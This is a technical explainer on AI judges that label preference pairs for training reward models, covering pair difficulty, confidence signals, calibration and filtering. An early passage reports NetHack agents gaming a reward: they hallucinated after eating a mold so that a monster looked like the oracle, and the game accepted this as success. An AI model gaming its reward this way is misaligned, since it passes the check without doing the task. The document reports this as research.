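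Rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the score, but it made a large one when the task was to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With the original prompt, agents learned to kill a yellow mold, eat its corpse and hallucinate until a nearby monster looked like the oracle, which the game accepted as success. With the reworded prompt, they went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

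The rewording was not quite neutral, because it also asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message more likely to show improvement. The comparison is between agents' behaviour, so it doesn't show how many labels changed. It does show that the effect of a slightly different reward depends on the task. An agent can raise its NetHack score in many ways, and it still finds one of them when the reward changes slightly. The oracle task has two very different solutions, and a small change in the reward can decide which one the agent finds.

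In Motif, a language model labelled a fixed collection of messages before training began. In a successor, ONI (2024), the language model labels messages while the agent plays, so the labels cover the situations the agent currently meets.

### Neighbouring states in a grid world

In the study by Lin and colleagues, the judges compared pairs of consecutive states, which differ as little as possible. The table gives the share of 1,000 pairs that each judge ranked correctly in each grid world, before any reward model smoothed the labels.

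| Judge | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4's results show that two states can be one step apart and still be easy to rank. The prompt described each state in words, so the judge only had to work out whether the change helped, not detect it in an image. With one locked door, Llama-3 8B's 54 per cent was only just above chance, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

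Locked doors probably make the weaker judges less accurate because the value of a step then depends on whether the agent has the key. A step away from the door may be progress while the agent still needs the key, but it is a mistake once the agent has it. A judge that overlooks this will get many such steps wrong. However, the table doesn't sort the errors by cause, and longer descriptions could also explain the drop. Some errors may be guesses, because the prompt allowed only yes or no even when the judge detected no difference.

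### Larger differences, better labels

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct early evidence on how the size of a change affects the judgements. Its judges compared images from seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and straightening a rope. Google's Gemini-Pro labelled six of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4V labelled the seventh, folding a cloth, on which Gemini-Pro had done poorly. The judge described and compared the two images, then chose one or abstained. The program discarded every pair on which the judge abstained.

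Wang and colleagues sorted pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true task progress. As the difference grew, correct labels generally became more common, and wrong labels and abstentions became rarer. The trend was clearest for the pole, the drawer and a task with a football. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this trend, so a high error rate in the group with the smallest differences doesn't by itself indicate a faulty judge.

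These errors carried over into the learned rewards. Wang and colleagues plotted the reward along an expert's run in three tasks. It should have climbed steadily, but it was noisy and had many local minima, where it fell and then recovered although the expert was making progress. In two of the tasks it still peaked where progress was greatest, but not in the third, sweeping a cube into a hole. Even so, a reward that is wrong about many single steps can still train a good policy. On the sweeping task, agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on labels computed from the benchmark's own reward, and on five of the other six tasks they did equally well.

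For the three table-top tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent so that the judge would focus on the object. This also hides the arm's movements before it touches anything. In the drawer task, all the images look alike until the drawer moves, so the labels can't guide the agent towards the handle. The agent presumably learned to approach it during its initial unguided exploration or by chance.

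### Two failed attempts

Close pairs are most common at the start of training, when nearly everything the agent does is a failure. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, give an example from a task where a robot arm must press a button. In one clip the arm drifts upwards, and in the other it drifts less far, back and to the left. They turned clips of ten steps into lists of coordinates and asked GPT-4o-mini which clip in each pair was better. Its labels matched the task's own reward ranking only 58.2 per cent of the time, and the agent learned little.

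Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity. A person might rank the two clips by their distance from the button or by the smoothness of the movement, but the reference label goes to the clip with the higher total reward, however small the margin, so a mismatch isn't clearly the judge's error.

RL-SaLLM-F queries the judge with the clips in both orders and discards the pair unless the same clip wins both times. This raised label accuracy from 58.2 to 64.8 per cent. Keeping the contradictory pairs as half-and-half labels harmed the reward model early in training.

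The other part of the method creates pairs that lie further apart. The language model writes an imagined clip that does better than the winner of the pair, and the program labels it as the better of the two. The imagined clip doesn't have to be physically possible, because it only teaches the reward model what progress looks like. With both parts in place, the accuracy on clips from the agent's own experience rose to 72.3 per cent. The judge hadn't changed, but as the agent improved, its experience contained more varied clips, which were easier to compare. Without the imagined clips, success rates fell sharply on the four tasks Tu and colleagues used for this comparison.

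The order check discarded 36.7 per cent of the pairs in the button task. If the 72.3 per cent accuracy refers to the labels that survived, GPT-4o-mini was right in both orders on about 46 per cent of all pairs and wrong in both on about 17.5 per cent. The check removes many pairs on which the judge was guessing or following the order, but on that reading more than a quarter of the labels it keeps are wrong.

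### Visual judges in 2026

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested whether ranking several images at once gives better rewards than comparing two. Their judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off. It ranked three, four or five images by progress on the task. To learn from a full ranking, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating the ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item:

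$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of images and $s_k$ is the score of the image in place $k$. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best image comes first with probability 0.67 and the second-best then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the correct order has probability 0.49. Ranking five images yields ten comparisons from a single query, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. But a longer list is more likely to include images that the judge can't tell apart.

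The table shows how often the trained robot arms succeeded, averaged over five runs. The oracle is a baseline that doesn't depend on the judge.

| Source of the reward | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query about two images | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
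| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

These figures don't show that rankings help. Many of the standard errors are between 10 and 20 points. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise one comparison in the button task, where fitting whole rankings of five gave 26 per cent success and splitting the same kind of rankings into pairs gave 7 per cent. This was one of nine such tests, and correcting for that raises its p-value from 0.045 to 0.405.

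The researchers avoided tasks that end with only a tiny visual change. The judges they tried were sensitive to changes in the field of view and struggled with grasping, so they needed several trials and camera settings to find tasks that worked. The success rates therefore come from tasks and camera settings that suited the judge, and both problems were still common enough in 2026 to limit what the researchers could test.

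Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, designed their reward to account for the problem of similar images. They first tested several judges on 100 pairs of images from each of ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 70 to 91 per cent of the pairs, depending on the task. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a caption, was right on only 7 per cent for opening a drawer. A model that missed the difference between the images would have scored about 50 per cent, so CLIP must have responded to the drawer, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its labels would have made them 93 per cent correct.

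VLM-AR3L trains two networks on the judge's labels. One gives each image a score, as usual. The other looks at two images and predicts which the judge would prefer. During training, the second network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, because consecutive images are often almost identical. The agent receives 1 if the network prefers the later image in both presentation orders, −1 if it prefers the earlier image in both, and 0 otherwise. The final reward averages this value with the first network's score.

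A longer interval makes it easier to get the sign of a change right. Suppose each step adds 0.1 to the true score, and the network's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two neighbouring scores then has an error with a standard deviation of 0.42, and its sign is wrong 41 per cent of the time. Over 16 steps the true difference is 1.6, and the sign is wrong less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Real errors on similar images tend to be similar and partly cancel, so the sign should be wrong less often over single steps than this calculation suggests. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the comparing network with differences between the learned scores, agents did worse, which they attribute to noise in those differences.

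Agents also did notably worse without the requirement that both orders agree. The confidence needed to earn a reward was only 0.52, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.08. The rule therefore filters out contradictions but very few weak preferences, and a preference just above the threshold earns the same reward as one with near-certain confidence.

The comparing network can also reward behaviour that no set of scores can. In a test called RingWorld, the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a closed loop. Every step is progress, but the scores can't rise at every step because each lap ends where it began. Agents learned the task from the comparisons but failed with the scores. However, the comparisons lack the protection that difference rewards give against loops, so a judge with circular preferences could give the agent a reward of 1 for every step round a useless circle.

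VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100 per cent success on six simpler tasks. VLM-AR3L did better on four Minecraft tasks, with success rates of 85 per cent for fighting a spider and 95 per cent for milking a cow, compared with 53 and 50 per cent for RL-VLM-F. Each figure comes from three training runs, with five test episodes per run at the best checkpoint, and RL-VLM-F's standard errors on these tasks are between 22 and 38 points. The advantage is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

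### How much errors on close pairs matter

According to a 2026 study of pair difficulty, judges are inconsistent mostly on close pairs, and these pairs matter least for ranking. The agent studies support the first point, at least for judges that look at images. The second is plausible for chatbot answers. If a judge ranks 20 answers but swaps two adjacent ones, 189 of the 190 pairs are still in the right order, and a chatbot trained to give the second-best answer is only slightly worse. Wu's experiment is a reason for caution even with chatbots, because reversing the labels on the closest pairs disturbed the reward model's rankings more than reversing labels at random.

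The claim looks much weaker for an agent, because every move takes it to a neighbouring state. Suppose 20 states lie in a line from the start to the target. A judge ranks every pair correctly except the 19 pairs of neighbours, which it ranks at random. Its accuracy over all pairs is 95 per cent, but its judgement of any single step is no better than chance.

Whether this harms the agent depends on which pairs the engineer collects. If they are all neighbours, as in the grid worlds of Lin and colleagues, half the labels are wrong and the reward model learns nothing. If the judge labels all 190 pairs once, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the states by their number of wins. Two neighbours in the middle of the line are then in the right order 62.5 per cent of the time, tied 25 per cent and reversed 12.5 per cent. If the engineer repeats the queries until the coin tosses average out to one half,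 every state has more wins than the one before it, so the whole order is correct.

The reward model can thus learn the value of steps too small for the judge to detect, because neighbouring states win different shares of their comparisons with distant states. This makes close pairs less important for agents too, but only if the data include distant pairs. Early in training they may not, since an agent that has never moved the drawer has no image of an open one. The imagined clips in RL-SaLLM-F supply these missing pairs. The reward model must also be able to distinguish neighbouring states. If it can't tell two images apart, it gives them the same score however many labels it has.

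When a reversal does get into the scores, a wider one is harder for an agent to get past. Suppose five states in a line should score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the second and third are swapped, so the scores run 0, 2, 1, 3, 4. Going all the way is still the best plan, but an agent that hasn't yet reached the fourth state has only learned that leaving the second one lowers its score. If it moves back and forth at random from the first state of the dip, its chance of crossing before backing out is one in two when the dip is one state wide and one in eleven when it is ten states wide. An agent that has learned to avoid the drop will try less often. The local minima that Wang and colleagues found were probably narrow enough to cross, since their agents still succeeded.

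### Changing one feature at a time

None of these comparisons isolates a single change, because two images from an agent's experience usually differ in the position of the arm, the object and the shadows at once. A wrong label therefore doesn't reveal which feature caused it. In a simulator, an engineer can test one change at a time by saving a state, then opening the drawer by exactly one centimetre or turning the camera by five degrees, and changing nothing else.

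The following table gives invented results of such a test for three judges. The engineer runs each query in both orders, and each figure is the average chance that the judge prefers the second image described.

| Pair | Sound judge | Judge that misses small changes | Judge that reacts to the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed; drawer open 1 cm | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Drawer closed; drawer open 10 cm | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
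| Drawer closed; drawer closed, camera turned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Drawer open 1 cm; drawer closed, camera turned | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The first two rows show how large a change must be before the judge detects it. In the third row nothing relevant has changed, so the right answer is an even split or an abstention. The last row sets the two features against each other. For the third judge, opening the drawer by a centimetre adds 1.39 to the log-odds and turning the camera adds 1.73, so it prefers the closed drawer 59 per cent of the time.

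The engineer should also make the same changes to both images at once, because a training run normally keeps the camera fixed. A judge that fails the third row may be harmless if its labels stay the same when the camera turns in both images. For judges that read text, the engineer can edit one sentence in the description of a state to change whether the agent holds the key, or whether the door is listed before the key. In either case, the engineer has to subtract the rate at which labels flip on an identical prompt from the measured flip rate.

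Without these controls, a flip rate is hard to interpret. In a 2026 study of moral judgements by language models, small changes to the content of a case flipped 12.4 per cent of the verdicts. Whether a verdict should flip depends on whether the new detail bears on the moral question, so the percentage alone could reflect good judgement, overreaction or a mixture.

The learned reward should be tested as well as the labels, because a reward model can correct labelling errors between neighbouring states or turn them into a dip in the score. On a path known to be good, the engineer can count the steps on which the learned score rises and measure the longest stretch over which it stays below an earlier peak. The agent has to cross that stretch by exploration, and its length can't be determined from the judge's accuracy or flip rate.

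## Does low confidence reveal wrong labels?

An engineer usually can't check a judge's labels against known answers, but can often find out which labels have low confidence. Averaging gives those labels less weight, filtering drops them, and methods such as PrefVLM send them to people. These methods help only if low-confidence labels are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs. On 600 of them its repeated answers nearly always agree, and on the other 400 they are split.

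| | Labels | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 600 | 552 | 48 | 92% |
| Low agreement | 400 | 232 | 168 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 784 | 216 | 78.4% |

Dropping the second group raises accuracy from 78.4 to 92 per cent but removes 40 per cent of the data (168 wrong labels and 232 right ones). A stricter threshold would make the remaining labels even more accurate but leave fewer of them.

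If the errors in both groups were random flips, discarding the 400 low-agreement labels would lose little information. For a pair on which people prefer one answer 90 per cent of the time, about 49 low-agreement labels carry as much information as one high-agreement label, so all 400 carry about as much as eight high-agreement labels.

But the 400 pairs probably include most of the close comparisons. Suppose two answers both name Cyril Ramaphosa, and only one adds that the user should check a recent source. If 58 per cent of people prefer the added advice, a judge that favours it 58 per cent of the time reflects their preferences correctly. A reward model trained on the other 600 pairs may learn to rank Ramaphosa above Zuma but learn nothing about the advice. Late in training, when most of the chatbot's answers name the right president, the reward model has to make distinctions like this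 one.

The confidence-weighted loss keeps such pairs. With a soft label of 0.58, the loss is smallest at a score gap of 0.32, compared with 2.44 for a label of 0.92. Weighting this way requires confidence figures that are roughly correct as probabilities, whereas a filter only requires them to rank the pairs correctly.

### Four signals

| Signal | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across repeated answers | One query per answer, often ten or more | A mistake that recurs every time looks like certainty |
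| Token probabilities | One query, or two to cover both orders; the probabilities must be accessible | Order bias and written reasoning can push them towards 0 or 1 |
| Stated confidence | A few extra words in each reply | The number may be unrelated to whether the label is right |
| Abstention | Almost nothing | Its frequency depends on the judge and the prompt |

Measuring agreement precisely takes many answers. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating a preference between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, takes 81 to 97 answers. Ten answers can distinguish a firm preference from an even split, but not a preference of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

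Abstentions are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because how often a judge abstains depends on the prompt and the judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges compared 1,000 pairs under several prompts, one of which forced a choice. Under two others, each judge abstained on 710 to 937 pairs, and switching between these two prompts changed a judge's abstention rate by 10 to 16 percentage points. Judges also differ under the same prompt, and *LLMAdBench* reports that large differences in how often judges declare ties change the measured agreement between them.

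A tie can also hide a preference. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o rated answers one at a time from 1 to 9, and its most probable score was the same for both answers in 17 per cent of RewardBench pairs. In 72 per cent of these ties, the average score weighted by GPT-4o's probabilities was higher for the better answer.

### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the labels it holds with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ labels into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

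$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of labels in group $m$, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If the judge in the example had an average confidence of 95 per cent on the 600 labels and 80 per cent on the 400, the error would be $0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.22$, or about 0.11.

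A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful for filtering. A judge that gave every label a confidence of 78.4 per cent would have an error of zero, but an engineer couldn't use that confidence to choose which labels to drop. The relevant measure for filtering is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The split into 600 and 400 labels has an AUROC of 0.74.

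*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured both properties for four open models on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench.

| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 0.092 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 0.059 | 0.485 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 0.082 | 0.726 |
| Token probability, averaged over both orders | 0.062 | 0.761 |

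Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but was no better than chance at separating right labels from wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, while token probabilities averaged over both response orders reached 0.69 to 0.82. Averaging helps because it removes confidence that comes only from a response's position.

A second test, in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of stated confidence. The researchers grouped 490 pairs by the judge's stated probability that answer A was better, then compared that probability with how often A won.

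| Range | Mean stated probability | A won | Mean token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The stated figures were informative at both ends of the scale but carried very little information in between. Token probabilities were far too extreme. Answers with an average probability of 0.98 won only 61 per cent of the time. In both studies, stated confidence was better calibrated than single-order token probabilities, but the results differ on whether it can rank labels. One possible reason is that the second study asked for the probability that A was better, while Badshah and colleagues asked for a confidence score.

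### Constitutional AI and written reasoning

Researchers have used token probabilities as soft labels since the early days of RLAIF. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues showed a judge a conversation, two answers and one of 16 principles drawn at random, such as a request to pick the less harmful answer. They rescaled the judge's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" to sum to one and trained the reward model on the result. This worked much better than using labels of 0 and 1, and they attribute the improvement to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

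When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent and no longer well calibrated. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped them, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20 to 80 per cent improved results slightly and 40 to 60 per cent improved them further, so they used the narrower range. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

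The loss is smallest at a score gap of 4.60 for a label of 0.99, but at a gap of 0.41 once the label is clamped to 0.6. When nearly every probability starts close to 0 or 1, clamping moves nearly every label to 0.4 or 0.6. The labels then have about the same effect as smoothed labels with an assumed error rate of 40 per cent. Clamping limits the damage from overconfidence, but it does not restore the lost distinction between doubtful and clear pairs. The evidence for the exact range is also thin, because Bai and colleagues describe their comparison as qualitative.

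Later measurements show that reasoning can remove much of this signal. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Its accuracy, using the mean of the distribution, fell slightly with reasoning, from 90.5 to 88.6 per cent. Reasoning also narrowed the distribution for Llama-3.1-8B, but raised its accuracy from 68.6 to 74.2 per cent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a small Qwen 3 model was more robust to every bias tested when it reasoned first. Reasoning may therefore improve a judge's labels while making the remaining errors harder to find.

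*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of confidence for judges that reason before answering: the judge's stated confidence, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority, and a probe. The probe is a linear formula, fitted to 4,000 pairs with known labels, that estimates from the judge's internal activity whether the verdict is right. The table gives calibration errors on human preference pairs.

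| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 67.2% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.9% | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Llama 70B | 66.0% | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.1% | 0.089 | 0.325 | 0.058 |

Repeated sampling gave the best figures for Qwen and by far the worst for the two Llama models, so an engineer needs to test a signal on each new judge before relying on it. The probe was the most dependable of the three signals tested and needed about a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling. However, it requires access to the judge's internals, and its confidence estimates were too low on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right.

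Reasoning also changes which signal ranks labels best. Among the judges in *SCOPE*, token probabilities were clearly better than stated confidence. On JudgeBench, however, the token probabilities of seven reasoning judges had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64, and their stated confidence between 0.47 and 0.69. For a judge that answers directly, it is therefore sensible to start with token probabilities, with the responses shown in both orders. For one that reasons, it is sensible to start by comparing stated confidence with repeated answers. Even the probe reached only 0.52 to 0.71 on JudgeBench, so any of these filters would miss many wrong labels.

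### Setting the threshold

To filter labels by confidence, an engineer has to choose a cut-off, even when the confidence figures are only roughly right. An engineer who wants at most 10 per cent errors might keep every label with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Badshah and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences. It kept 81 to 95 per cent of the labels, and 18 to 25 per cent of those kept were wrong.

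Their own method sets the threshold with human labels. It chooses the loosest threshold at which the $k$ labels kept contain $m$ errors, where

$$m + 1 \le \alpha k$$

and $\alpha$ is the target error rate. With a target of 10 per cent and 200 labels kept, at most 19 may be wrong. The extra 1 allows for the next label being wrong. If new pairs come from the same source as the human-labelled ones, the expected error rate among accepted labels is then at most $\alpha$.

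With a target error rate of 10 per cent on MT-Bench, the method kept 25 per cent of the labels from Qwen2.5-7B and 54 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. For Llama, it kept 95 per cent at a target of 20 per cent and 7 per cent at a target of 5 per cent. A judge that is right about three-quarters of the time can therefore produce labels that are more than 90 per cent accurate, but only if close to half or more of its labels are discarded.

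The guarantee is harder to keep in chatbot training because the answers change as the chatbot improves. Pairs of good answers may be harder to rank than the pairs used to set the threshold, so the engineer would have to collect new human labels from time to time and set the threshold again.

### Does filtering improve the trained model?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied how noisy labels affect a trained model. They used direct preference optimization to train a 770-million-parameter language model to summarise posts and hold helpful conversations, and treated scores from an 11-billion-parameter model as the truth. They then corrupted the labels by flipping them at random, drawing them from a Bradley-Terry model, or adding random errors to the scores before comparing them. The last two methods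 produce more mistakes on pairs with close scores.

The win rate was how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's. When fewer than 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50 per cent.

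Gao and colleagues tried two common forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, and neither solved the problem. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network that training switches off at random, made results significantly worse.

Selecting pairs by confidence helped when the noise fell mainly on close pairs. A threshold of 0.8, equivalent to a score gap of 1.39, removed more than half of the data and still improved the trained model at every noise level. It did not help against random flips, because these are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance with every kind of noise.

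The confidence in this experiment came from the true scores, which no engineer has, so the gains show what a nearly perfect signal of difficulty could achieve. The win rate is also a coarse test, because a model can beat its starting point by avoiding obvious faults even if the filter has removed the pairs it needed to learn finer distinctions.

Lin, Lu and colleagues used a more realistic filter, the gap between the scores that a reward model already trained on the full dataset gave the two responses in each pair. To check it, they had GPT-4 compare 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. Among the 20 per cent of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times for more than half, and it matched the dataset's labels 83 per cent of the time. Among the 20 per cent with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous for fewer than 40 per cent and matched the labels less than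 half the time. Chatbots trained without the small-gap pairs won more comparisons judged by GPT-4.

This is evidence against worrying too much about losing close pairs, but the theory behind it is weaker than the experiment. Lin, Lu and colleagues argue that a plain label distorts the loss most on close pairs. Their formula for the squared distortion on one pair is $(1-p)^2 d^2$, where $p$ is the true preference for the better answer and $d$ is the score gap. They average the two factors separately, which treats them as unrelated. But in a well-fitted reward model $d$ is the log-odds of $p$, so the distortion is zero for an evenly split pair and largest when $p$ is about 0.78. They also report higher "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy implied by the reward model's own score gaps. Training on clearer pairs could raise that figure just by widening the gaps.

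Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, measured confidence with a separate network. They ran it ten times with random parts switched off and favoured the pairs on which its predictions were most certain. After three rounds of training on newly generated pairs, a chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 13.0 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for ordinary direct preference optimization. This comparison does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the additional data. Gains in mathematics were tiny, for example from 88.3 to 88.6 per cent on a set of school problems.

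### Confident mistakes

In the example of 1,000 pairs, the filter keeps all 48 wrong labels that have high agreement. If these errors share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the reward model learns that bias even though 92 per cent of the labels it trains on are correct.

A judge's repeated answers can agree with one another even when it is guessing. In tests by Radharapu and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout was right on 50.1 per cent of the pairs in a set of coding problems. The calibration error of its repeated answers was 0.47, so they must have agreed with one another about 97 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence on the same problems had a calibration error of only 0.016, so that confidence averaged about 50 per cent. An engineer could have told from the stated confidence, but not from the repeated answers, that the whole batch was worthless.

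Abstention can also fail to reveal wrong labels. In VLM-PBRS, Ovis2 almost never abstained on the drawer and door tasks, although its labels there were no better than chance. The judges in RL-VLM-F did abstain more often as images became more alike, so abstention can signal a hard pair for some judges. A low abstention rate suggests reliable labels only if the judge abstains when tested on pairs it is known to find hard.

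Sending doubtful cases to a second model helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 verdicts about whether, or how well, a text met a criterion. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Their confidence was useful for ranking their errors on six of the seven sets with graded ratings. But when Jev was wrong with high confidence, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if the models' errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

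Passing uncertain verdicts to a language model therefore gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds knowing the answers. Using more expensive models as the second judge gained at most 1.7 points. Some of the shared "errors" may come from human raters following conventions that the criteria didn't state, and the judges assessed single texts rather than pairs. Still, these judges are among the most recent anyone has tested in this way.

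Disagreement between models can still mark doubtful pairs, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) therefore argues against discarding weak judges. After each judge has been calibrated on items with known answers, the weak judges' disagreements help identify uncertain items, though they help least when the panel is already redundant. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found 51 items that all nine of its judges got wrong.

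People give a better second opinion because their mistakes are less likely to match the judge's. If they labelled the 400 low-agreement pairs in the example and were right on 90 per cent of them, the full set of 1,000 would be 91.2 per cent accurate, almost as accurate as the filtered set, with no pairs lost. If people also find close pairs hard and are right on only 70 per cent of the 400, the full set would be 83.2 per cent accurate.

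If people review only the doubtful pairs, the 48 confident mistakes go uncorrected, so people should also review some of the pairs the judge was sure about. A random 100 of the 600 confident pairs would contain about eight wrong labels. That is too few to measure a bias precisely, but if seven of the eight favoured the longer answer, the engineer would know to test next for a bias towards length.
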